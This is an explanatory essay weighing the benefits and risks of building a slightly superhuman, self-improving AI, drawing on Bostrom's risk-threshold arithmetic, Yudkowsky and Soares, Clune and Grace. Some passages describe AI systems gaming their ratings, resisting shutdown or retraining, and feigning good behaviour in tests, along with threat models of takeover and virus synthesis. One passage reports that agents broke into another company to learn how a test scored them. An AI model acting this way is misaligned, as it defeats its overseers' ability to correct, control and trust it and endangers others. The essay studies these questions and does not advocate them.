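# Is a Slightly Superhuman, Fast, Self-Improving Intelligence Worth the Risk of Building?

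## What kind of machine the question is about

A slightly superhuman, fast, self-improving intelligence is a hypothetical AI system that reasons somewhat better than the most able people at most intellectual work, reasons much faster than they do, and can make itself or its successors more capable. Supporters hope it would bring cures, longer lives and great wealth, while opponents fear it would kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the possible benefits justify the risk, partly because they picture different machines.

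The founding text of this discussion is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. It describes a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, until human intelligence lay far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wanted the machine built, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes that condition when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but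 the philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). Researchers now call the problem behind Good's condition alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend.

### Better, faster, self-improving

Unlike Good's machine, which is far ahead of people in every field, a slightly superhuman machine is only a little ahead. Its speed and self-improvement do not depend on that lead.

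Speed, superhuman ability and self-improvement are separate properties, and three imaginary programs that copy a competent mathematician's mind could each have just one of them. The fast copy thinks exactly as she does, only 10,000 times as quickly, so it gets through a year of her thinking in about 53 minutes. It never has an idea she would not have reached eventually. The clever copy works at her pace but sees connections that no living mathematician would see. The tinkering copy is only as quick and clever as she is, but it rewrites its own code and will be a little better next year.

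The fast copy has what philosophers call a speed advantage, meaning it does the same thinking in less clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known illustration in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes in full. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, the mind watches it fall toward the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which the mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter.) The cup and everything else outside the machine still move at their usual speed.

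Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this case, a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He doubted that the weak kind could ever amount to the strong kind. As an example, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The example is persuasive about dogs, but its implications for a mind already at the level of the best scientists are less clear, because humans have gained new insights over time, as they did in the thousand years between medieval mathematics and today's.

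Vinge's two terms have no obvious place for a mind that is fast and also slightly better than ours, but Chalmers's scale does. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. The machine in question is an AI+ that has not become an AI++.

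One premise of Chalmers's main argument is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable. Anyone who thinks that a slightly superhuman machine could remain slightly superhuman has to reject this premise or rely on one of the obstacles. The scale also depends on the assumption that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers adopts as a simplification and admits that others may dispute.

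Self-improvement comes in degrees as well. In the loosest sense, an AI system improves itself whenever it contributes to its own capability or that of its successors, and systems that do part of the work in AI laboratories already do this. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger form in which each gain makes the next one easier or faster to reach. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement so strong that progress keeps accelerating and AI soon far surpasses human ability.

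Chalmers supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, they speed up too, so the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total never passes four years. This "speed explosion" requires no increase in intelligence. Now suppose each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the one before. After ten generations, about a day and a half short of four years, the machine is 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, if such a multiple means anything. The laws of physics would end the series at some point, and Chalmers does not offer it as a forecast (he thinks that software, rather than hardware, is the main obstacle to AI). But it shows how a process that produces modest gains in intelligence can produce enormous gains in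 speed.

Bostrom's 2014 book sorts superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares speed with numbers using the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Quality superintelligence is the ability to do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's standard for it as a mind at least as fast as a human one and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A slightly superhuman machine would not meet that standard, but it could still qualify as a speed superintelligence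 and, since its owners can copy software cheaply, as a collective one. Bostrom also holds that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so a machine that is superhuman only in speed could still lead to quality superintelligence.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

AI systems now match or beat the best people on some work whose results a computer or a laboratory can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had worked out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The full version is more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* says that a week later Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that several independent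 programs had accepted the proof and that it proves the intended statement. It has not yet had a full human reading, and other specialists are still reconstructing the reasoning in ordinary mathematics. In the same week Anthropic's rival OpenAI and its partner Onava announced that an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 had proposed designs for small proteins. Of the 322 candidates that reached the laboratory, 35 bound to their targets, but nobody yet knows whether any would work as a medicine. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that this version of Claude, given up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, as scored by hidden tests.

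Claude Opus 5.5 does much worse at ordinary freelance jobs. The Remote Labor Index compares an AI system's work on 240 real freelance jobs with work that the client had accepted. El País gives Opus 5.5 a score of 21.25% in November and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, 41.25%. Scores fall further on long assignments in which the model has to find the relevant facts for itself. In one task of GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the model must search about 2,000 files from a mock company buyout. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a second-hand source, reports that the best model completes 12% of the test and that nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that its own agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four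 hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, but remain weak at research judgement and planning experiments. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, so the gap is closing fast. No system is yet slightly superhuman in the sense defined above, which requires an advantage at *most* intellectual work, although present systems are well past that mark in some areas.

### Worth the risk, compared with what?

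Humanity has at least four options, though people who ask whether the machine is worth the risk often consider only building it or not building it. The four are: never build it, build it as soon as possible, build it later after more work on safety, or build something more limited, such as a system that its makers confine or bind with rules so that people can examine its results before using them. Vinge attributes that last idea to the engineer Eric Drexler and rejects it as impractical.

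Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares belong under "later", though they are easily mistaken for supporters of "never" because their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide ban. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

All four carry some risk. Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, and forgoing the machine means giving up whatever it could have done for them. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

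The catastrophe probability is the chance that building the system kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. The acceptable-risk threshold is the highest catastrophe probability at which building still has the better expected outcome, under stated assumptions. Bostrom's simplest model finds this threshold by comparing expected years of life. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If the catastrophe probability is x and a catastrophe kills everyone at once, building gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

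This figure is the highest tolerable risk under those assumptions, not an estimate of the actual risk, and it changes greatly when the assumptions change. The 1,400 years depend on the machine ending ageing, which one only slightly better than human scientists may or may not be able to do. If success added just 20 years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

The general version of the model uses the mortality hazard, the chance per year that a person dies. A constant hazard of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m years, so 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% and 1,400 years to about 0.07%. Write m₀ for the hazard before the machine and m₁ for the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. Launching at once then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

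x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

A better life after the launch raises the threshold, and a smaller fall in the hazard lowers it.

Discounting and diminishing marginal utility both reduce the value of the extra years, and so lower the threshold. A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today, and simple arithmetic with Bostrom's two hazards gives a threshold of about 44% instead of 97%. Diminishing marginal utility means that each extra unit of a good, such as income or years of life, adds less value than the one before. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the threshold without discounting would be about 83%.

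All these thresholds compare building now with never building, so a launch can pass them easily and still be worse than waiting. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% today and five years of safety work would cut it to 5%. Under Bostrom's hazard rates, people now alive can expect an average of 40 more years each if the machine is never built, 1,120 if it is built now, and about 1,178 if it is built in five years. The last figure accounts for the roughly 12% of people who would die during the wait. If five years of work cut the risk only to 10%, building now would be very slightly better than waiting.

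The calculations also depend on whose interests count. They use a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. On an impersonal view, the good of all possible future people counts too, including those who will exist only if we choose one way. The loss from a catastrophe then includes every later generation, and a delay that looks unbearable to people now alive can be worth accepting for a safer launch. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, sets the impersonal view aside, and a note at the head of the online version warns that judging which timeline is best overall would mean weighing important factors that the paper does not cover.

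## The case for building it soon

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune gives three reasons for building a technology he considers tremendously dangerous. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI, so he has a stake in the answer. He has also called for more attention to AI safety for years and co-wrote a 2024 *Science* paper on managing extreme AI risks.

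One reason Clune gives is that he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Children die of leukaemia, parents develop Alzheimer's, many people lack clean water or schooling, and humans destroy ecosystems because they know no other way to get what they want. Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the planet and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He expects massive disruption before then, and says society will have to rethink how it distributes resources. But he doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or say how high it would have to be for him to stop, so readers can't check his comparison of benefits and risks.

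He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. This doesn't show that the AI is worth the risk. If it is coming anyway, a careful researcher can only ask whether joining in makes the outcome better than staying out. It might not, since one more company in the field could bring the AI sooner and leave less time for safety work. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, because every laboratory can give the same reason for going ahead, and if they all act on it, somebody will build the AI.

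His remaining reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. Clune works on open-ended algorithms, programs that keep generating new things instead of stopping at a fixed goal. One he cites, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Another, Automated Capability Discovery, uses a model to explore what models can do. He says such methods find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which helps developers fix them. This is useful, but it doesn't show how many failures remain, and developers would have to keep finding them while the system was improving itself. Clune has also co-written papers warning that open-ended algorithms are themselves risky, because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

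### The heart patient

Bostrom gives the numbers that Clune leaves out. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive within some decades. There are 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. He adds that an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, so forgoing it also leaves humanity more exposed to other disasters.

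His heart patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. With one, the patient may die during surgery but, if it goes well, gains many years in better health. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value later years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon.

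The comparison with surgery fits Bostrom's model, in which success makes the average remaining life 35 times as long. The ratio is the same for a patient with six months left who could live seventeen and a half years if an operation succeeded, and many such patients would accept a dangerous operation. Yet someone with 40 good years ahead might refuse the same odds at the same ratio, and most people alive today are closer to that position than to the patient's. Whether the ratio is all that matters depends on how people value years of life, which Bostrom takes up later in the paper.

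In another respect, the comparison with surgery is too favorable to building superintelligence. A surgeon can tell the patient how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so the odds are disputed. The patient also consents only for one person, whereas a superintelligence would affect everyone. Still, Bostrom is right to reject the comparison with Russian roulette, because people would keep dying as they do now if humanity refused to build the machine.

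### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares 1,400 more years of life after an immediate launch with 40 if humanity never launches. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He bases the 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. He calls this estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and a superintelligence could prevent some of those too.

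The 97% threshold depends little on the length of the prize. It would be 94% at 700 years and still 80% at 200. It falls far only when the gain is of a familiar size, such as an increase from 40 years to 60, for which the threshold is 33%.

The general rule can also account for changes in quality of life. With quality weights q and yearly hazards m, the future is worth q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years without the machine and q₁/m₁ after a successful launch, so the risk has to stay below 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀). If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case. If it were ten times as good, the limits would be 99.7% and 93%.

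The 60-year figures show that the case does not strictly need a cure for ageing if life improves enough. Even with no extra years, doubling the quality of life would justify a risk of up to 50%. But "twice as good" is a strong claim in this model. It means that a person would give up two years of their present life for one year of the new one, and would be indifferent between their present prospects and a coin toss that gives them 40 of the new years on heads and kills them today on tails. Nobody has measured how good life would be after such a launch, so the weight is a guess about the future as well as a value judgement.

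Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk of extinction at which launching and not launching give the same expected years of life. He does not recommend a launch at that risk, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his timing models, a short pause once the machine is ready often does better than an immediate launch. He seems slightly more confident in the PDF than in the online version. In the PDF he writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while online he writes "plausible" and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

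Still, Bostrom writes in his abstract that even high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", and some readers understandably take the paper as advice. Futurism's *Matrix Math* summarises it as an argument that advanced AI may well cause extinction but is worth the risk, and quotes a *Wired* interview in which Bostrom calls himself "a fretful optimist". The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. He complains that it doesn't discuss consent, and guesses that the average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

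### When later years count for less

The first version of the model gives a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. Bostrom therefore adds a discount rate for pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. The rate does not cover the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the mortality hazard already accounts for that.

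With a constant yearly risk of death m and a discount rate ρ, a life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years, so discounting works like an extra chance of dying each year. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years that people can expect today are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The longer life is then worth 1.8 times as much as the shorter one, compared with 35 times without discounting, so the threshold is only about 44%. The threshold would be 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at a rate of 5%.

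If later life is also twice as good, the prize rises to 65.1 discounted years and the threshold to about 72%. Bostrom's results agree with this arithmetic. When he assumes a 3% rate and no progress in safety, the best policy is to launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. When he doubles the quality of later life, the best policy is to launch at a 50% risk but never at 80%.

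If future years of life are discounted, extreme longevity adds almost nothing to the case. At a 3% discount rate, a life that never ended would be worth 33.3 discounted years, barely more than the 32.6 for a life of 1,400 years, so even immortality would raise the threshold only to 45%. Anyone who applies an ordinary discount rate to years of life therefore has to justify high risks by arguing that life would be better as well as longer. Supporters can reply that there is no good reason to discount at all, because a year of someone's life is worth no less to them if it falls in a later century. That position is respectable, and it restores the 97% threshold.

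The model's constant hazard of 2.5% a year also overstates current deaths. In a population of about 8 billion, it implies 200 million deaths a year, or roughly 550,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The figures differ because real people face a low risk for most of their lives and a high one at the end. This doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on averages. It does matter with discounting, because real people get more of their remaining years soon, when those years count for most. If everybody had exactly 40 years left, those years would be worth 23.3 discounted years instead of 18.2, and the threshold would be 28% instead of 44%. The true figure probably lies between the two, since some people have 70 years left and others have two. The simplification also exaggerates how many people would die during a delay. About 12% die within five years at the model's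 hazard, compared with about 4% at the present rate.

### When each extra year is worth less

A long life may also be worth less than its length suggests. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them, even with $10,000 added to the winning side. Yet anyone who values every year equally should accept once there is any such bonus. To allow for this he uses a standard formula from economics,

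u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where x is the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years, u(x) is their value to the person who lives them, and γ is the curvature. If γ is zero, every year adds the same value. The higher γ is, the faster the value of an additional year falls as life gets longer.

Bostrom's middle value for risk aversion is 0.26, which he takes from health economists' estimates of how people trade length of life against other things. The value of a life then grows as its length to the power of 0.74, so a life twice as long is 1.67 times as valuable, and one 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable. Without discounting, the 97% threshold falls only to 93%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the threshold falls from 72% to about 61%, or to 66% at his low value of 0.15 and 56% at his high value of 0.35. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does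 not radically change the results.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of γ. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in return for a doubled life. Many people would surely refuse that as well. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance, which hardly sounds eccentric, has a curvature of about 0.85 under the same formula. This person's threshold for the machine is 42% without discounting, and 18% with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good. The health economists' estimates presumably reflect choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they still hold over centuries.

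Some people go further and think that a life is more or less complete at around 70, so that later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He suspects that people who hold it are thinking of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which rejuvenation would remove. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living even in poor health, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

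### How much depends on quick rejuvenation

All the figures for 1,400 years assume that a successful launch lowers the death rate at once. But a machine would first have to discover treatments, and people would have to test them, manufacture them and deliver them to billions of patients. Haggstrom recalls that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, built his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* around the idea of a century of scientific progress in a decade. At that pace, a cure for ageing would arrive ten years after the launch if it is a century of ordinary research away, and twenty years after if it is two centuries away. The table gives the tolerable risk for several such cases. It uses Bostrom's hazard rates and assumes that quality of life stays the same, people die at today's rate until the treatments arrive, and each extra year is worth as much as the one before.

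| What a successful launch brings | Highest tolerable risk, no discounting | Highest tolerable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years on average, at once | 97% | 44% |
| Rejuvenation after 10 years | 96% | 31% |
| Rejuvenation after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
| Rejuvenation after 40 years | 93% | 8% |
| A one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 19% |
| 60 years on average | 33% | 15% |

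Without discounting, speed hardly matters. Even a 40-year delay, during which well over half of the people now alive would die in this model, leaves the threshold above 90% because the survivors gain so much. The result also depends heavily on the possibility of a very long life. In the fifth row, the one-in-ten chance of rejuvenation accounts for 140 of the 194 years people can expect after a successful launch. With a 3% discount rate, speed matters a great deal, and a 20-year delay cuts the tolerable risk by more than half.

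The definition of superintelligence matters to Bostrom's argument if the machine is only slightly better than the best scientists, though he declines to define the term precisely on the grounds that his argument does not depend on it. Such a machine might do their research much faster and still have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish, which would put it in one of the lower rows of the table. Its makers would then need a lower probability of catastrophe to justify launching it, though a more modest machine might also be less dangerous.

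Ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by narrower AI systems, might also find the same treatments. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would be a reason to delay the launch, possibly for a long time. It would also weaken the case for launching in the now-or-never choice, where the 97% threshold depends largely on the assumption that people would otherwise keep dying at today's rate. If rejuvenation were certain to arrive in 30 years without superintelligence, people who never launched could expect to live about 682 more years on average, instead of 40. The threshold would then fall to 51% without discounting and 36% with it.

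The acceptable risk also depends on how bad failure would be. Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone immediately, and gives that outcome a value of zero. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, perhaps even 100%. But survival under a hostile or indifferent machine might be worse than death. If failure were as bad for people as success would be good, the now-or-never threshold would be 49% without discounting and 22% at a 3% discount rate.

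## The case against building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the long lives in Bostrom's model hardly matter, because the chance of anyone living them is tiny.

### Why they expect a launch to fail

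Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the way companies make AI systems. Engineers do not write an aim into the program. They run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they cannot read off from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. (An aim, in this argument, needs no feelings behind it. It is an outcome that the system's choices tend to bring about.)

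Many different aims produce the same good scores. Suppose a company trains an assistant to please customers and measures success by their ratings. An assistant that aims to please customers and one that aims for high ratings will behave identically as long as pleasing customers is the only way to get high ratings. They will behave differently once they can alter the ratings themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and left many descendants, but produced people who like sweet things and now make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception.

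The next step in the argument is that a capable system with the wrong aim would resist correction. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Switching the system off would stop it from pursuing its aim, and retraining could replace that aim, so a system that can plan has a reason to prevent both. While it is still weak, the best way to do that may be to behave well in tests, so good test results would be poor evidence that its aims are good.

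The last argument is that there may be no second try. Engineers can study an aeroplane crash and change the design, but they couldn't learn from a first serious AI failure that killed them. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the good behaviour of a system that could not take over doesn't show what a stronger one would do when it could. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of getting any one launch right. If it could survive its failures, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If instead three companies each launch a system with the same odds and any failure is fatal, the chance that all three go well is 34%.

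This last step is weakest for a machine only slightly ahead of people, since people might still be able to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect its lead to stay small. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists among their book's claims that there is no ceiling at human level, and that the goals specified in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself.

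### Rushing or doing it properly

Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree with Clune and Bostrom about how large the benefits could be. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky writes that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. He spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible, until he concluded that alignment would not happen automatically.

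They answer Bostrom's argument about the dying by saying that a misaligned system delivers none of the benefits. Delay would cost lives if the machine could save them, but in their view a misaligned machine "kills exactly the same people". They therefore see the choice as one between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, and reject "now or never" as a false dichotomy.

They also think that sick people have better options. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, narrow AI systems can speed it up, and people who die in the meantime can have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Whether preservation is the better option depends on the risk of building now. If that risk is 95%, building now offers a dying person at most a 5% chance of a long life, and preservation is better if there is more than a 5% chance that it works and that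 somebody later launches a safe superintelligence. If the risk is 20%, the chance of both would have to exceed 80%, which is high for a technique that has never revived anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a moral objection that depends less on the estimate. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they accept the risk.

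### What Bostrom's model leaves out

Consent is central to Haggstrom's criticism of Bostrom. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deflect criticism. If readers call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only calculated what the person-affecting view implies. Haggstrom thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish that half of the analysis now and postpone the other half.

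Haggstrom's point about preferences is a stronger objection to the model, which counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want. He reads Bostrom as concluding that people's concern for one another largely cancels out because it is mutual. That reasoning doesn't apply to future generations, who can't return the concern. Haggstrom, who is alive now, wants humanity to continue after him, and the model gives that wish no weight.

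A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Let K be the number of years of their own life that a person would trade for humanity's survival after their death, and suppose that humanity survives unless a launch fails. Never launching is then worth 40 + K to that person, and launching is worth (1 − x)(1,400 + K), so the threshold is

1 − (40 + K) / (1,400 + K).

With K at zero, the threshold is Bostrom's 97%. Someone who would give up their remaining 40 years to lower the chance of extinction by four percentage points has a K of 1,000 and a threshold of 57%. Someone who would do it for one percentage point has a K of 4,000 and a threshold of 25%. These are existing people with a strong but ordinary wish about what happens after they die, and they need not hold the impersonal view of ethics.

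### Gaps in the argument

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the general argument that AI poses an existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make a confident version of that argument. Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her list applies better than most to the slightly superhuman AI considered here.

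Grace doubts that slightly wrong aims would be disastrous. Humans do not all have the same values, so she argues that there must be a range of aims that are no worse than letting some other human decide the future. A system's aims only need to fall within that range. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile: if a system's aims leave out boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose is badly wrong, but models that learn from photographs of faces do not leave off noses, and AI systems might learn human values just as well.

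One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator imitates typical examples, while a capable planner searches for whatever scores highest. Such a search tends to find options that score well but aren't what people wanted. Grace also concedes that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended aims, in which case its real aims could be almost anything. Her objection is much stronger against small errors of learning than against deception, and nobody knows which of these problems developers would face in a machine this capable.

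Grace also questions whether AI systems will pursue their aims single-mindedly. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees without looking for new ways to do it. At the other extreme, she imagines a machine that upgrades the house, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68. A system made of a huge number of "if X, do Y" rules could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a cleverer way to do it. Customers might prefer this kind of system, as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules.

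Events since 2022 count against part of this argument. Grace described a world where most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, like the text and image generators of the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), companies, consumers and governments now increasingly use agents, some of which contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, mainly to learn how a test scored them. They worked persistently toward an outcome OpenAI did not want, though they were far from trying to control everything.

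A self-improving system might also become more single-minded by removing its own inconsistencies. Grace thinks this pressure is real but shows that it needn't produce any particular result. Take a system that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and corrects this by valuing the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such useless corrections are rarer than useful ones, so this objection only weakens the argument.

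Her list also includes an objection to the idea that greater intelligence brings power. Humans dominate other species largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, not because each individual is so clever. A machine slightly cleverer than one person would still face the combined knowledge and resources of billions. But it could draw on much of that knowledge too, because people have written it down.

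In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a new virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings the whole thing down. He says that if it were easy, drug design would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a human into building the virus, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares explain how a system could gain access to a laboratory, but they don't answer Xing's point that most designs would fail there, although a fast machine with many copies could tolerate many failures.

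Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains to the same outlet that claims of extinction are not falsifiable. When asked for detail, Yudkowsky usually answers that one can predict losing to a far better chess player without predicting the moves. The analogy is fair but limited, because chess predictions rest on thousands of past games, and nobody has a record of slightly superhuman machines against humanity.

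Amodei also doubts this style of argument in general. In a passage from *The Adolescence of Technology* that Haggstrom quotes, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. Haggstrom replies that everyone knows there are complications, and that if laboratory work has taught Amodei that they will favour humanity, he should explain how. Haggstrom is right that complexity alone isn't reassuring, but it does count against near-certainty in either direction.

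The two sides disagree more sharply about whether people could recover from a failure than about any of the points above. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two of the guests were the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast abilities will arrive and whether mistakes will be recoverable. LeCun expects gradual development in which defences keep pace with attacks and new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to the most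 complex software ever written running without a bug for a century or more. His comparison supports the claim that nobody can guarantee safety, but a launch could be worth the risk without a guarantee.

### How likely informed people think it is

The largest surveys on this question come from AI Impacts, which polls people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each received one of three versions of the question. Among the 1,321 who got the general version, quoted above, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

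AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 19,874 people were invited and 10% responded. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

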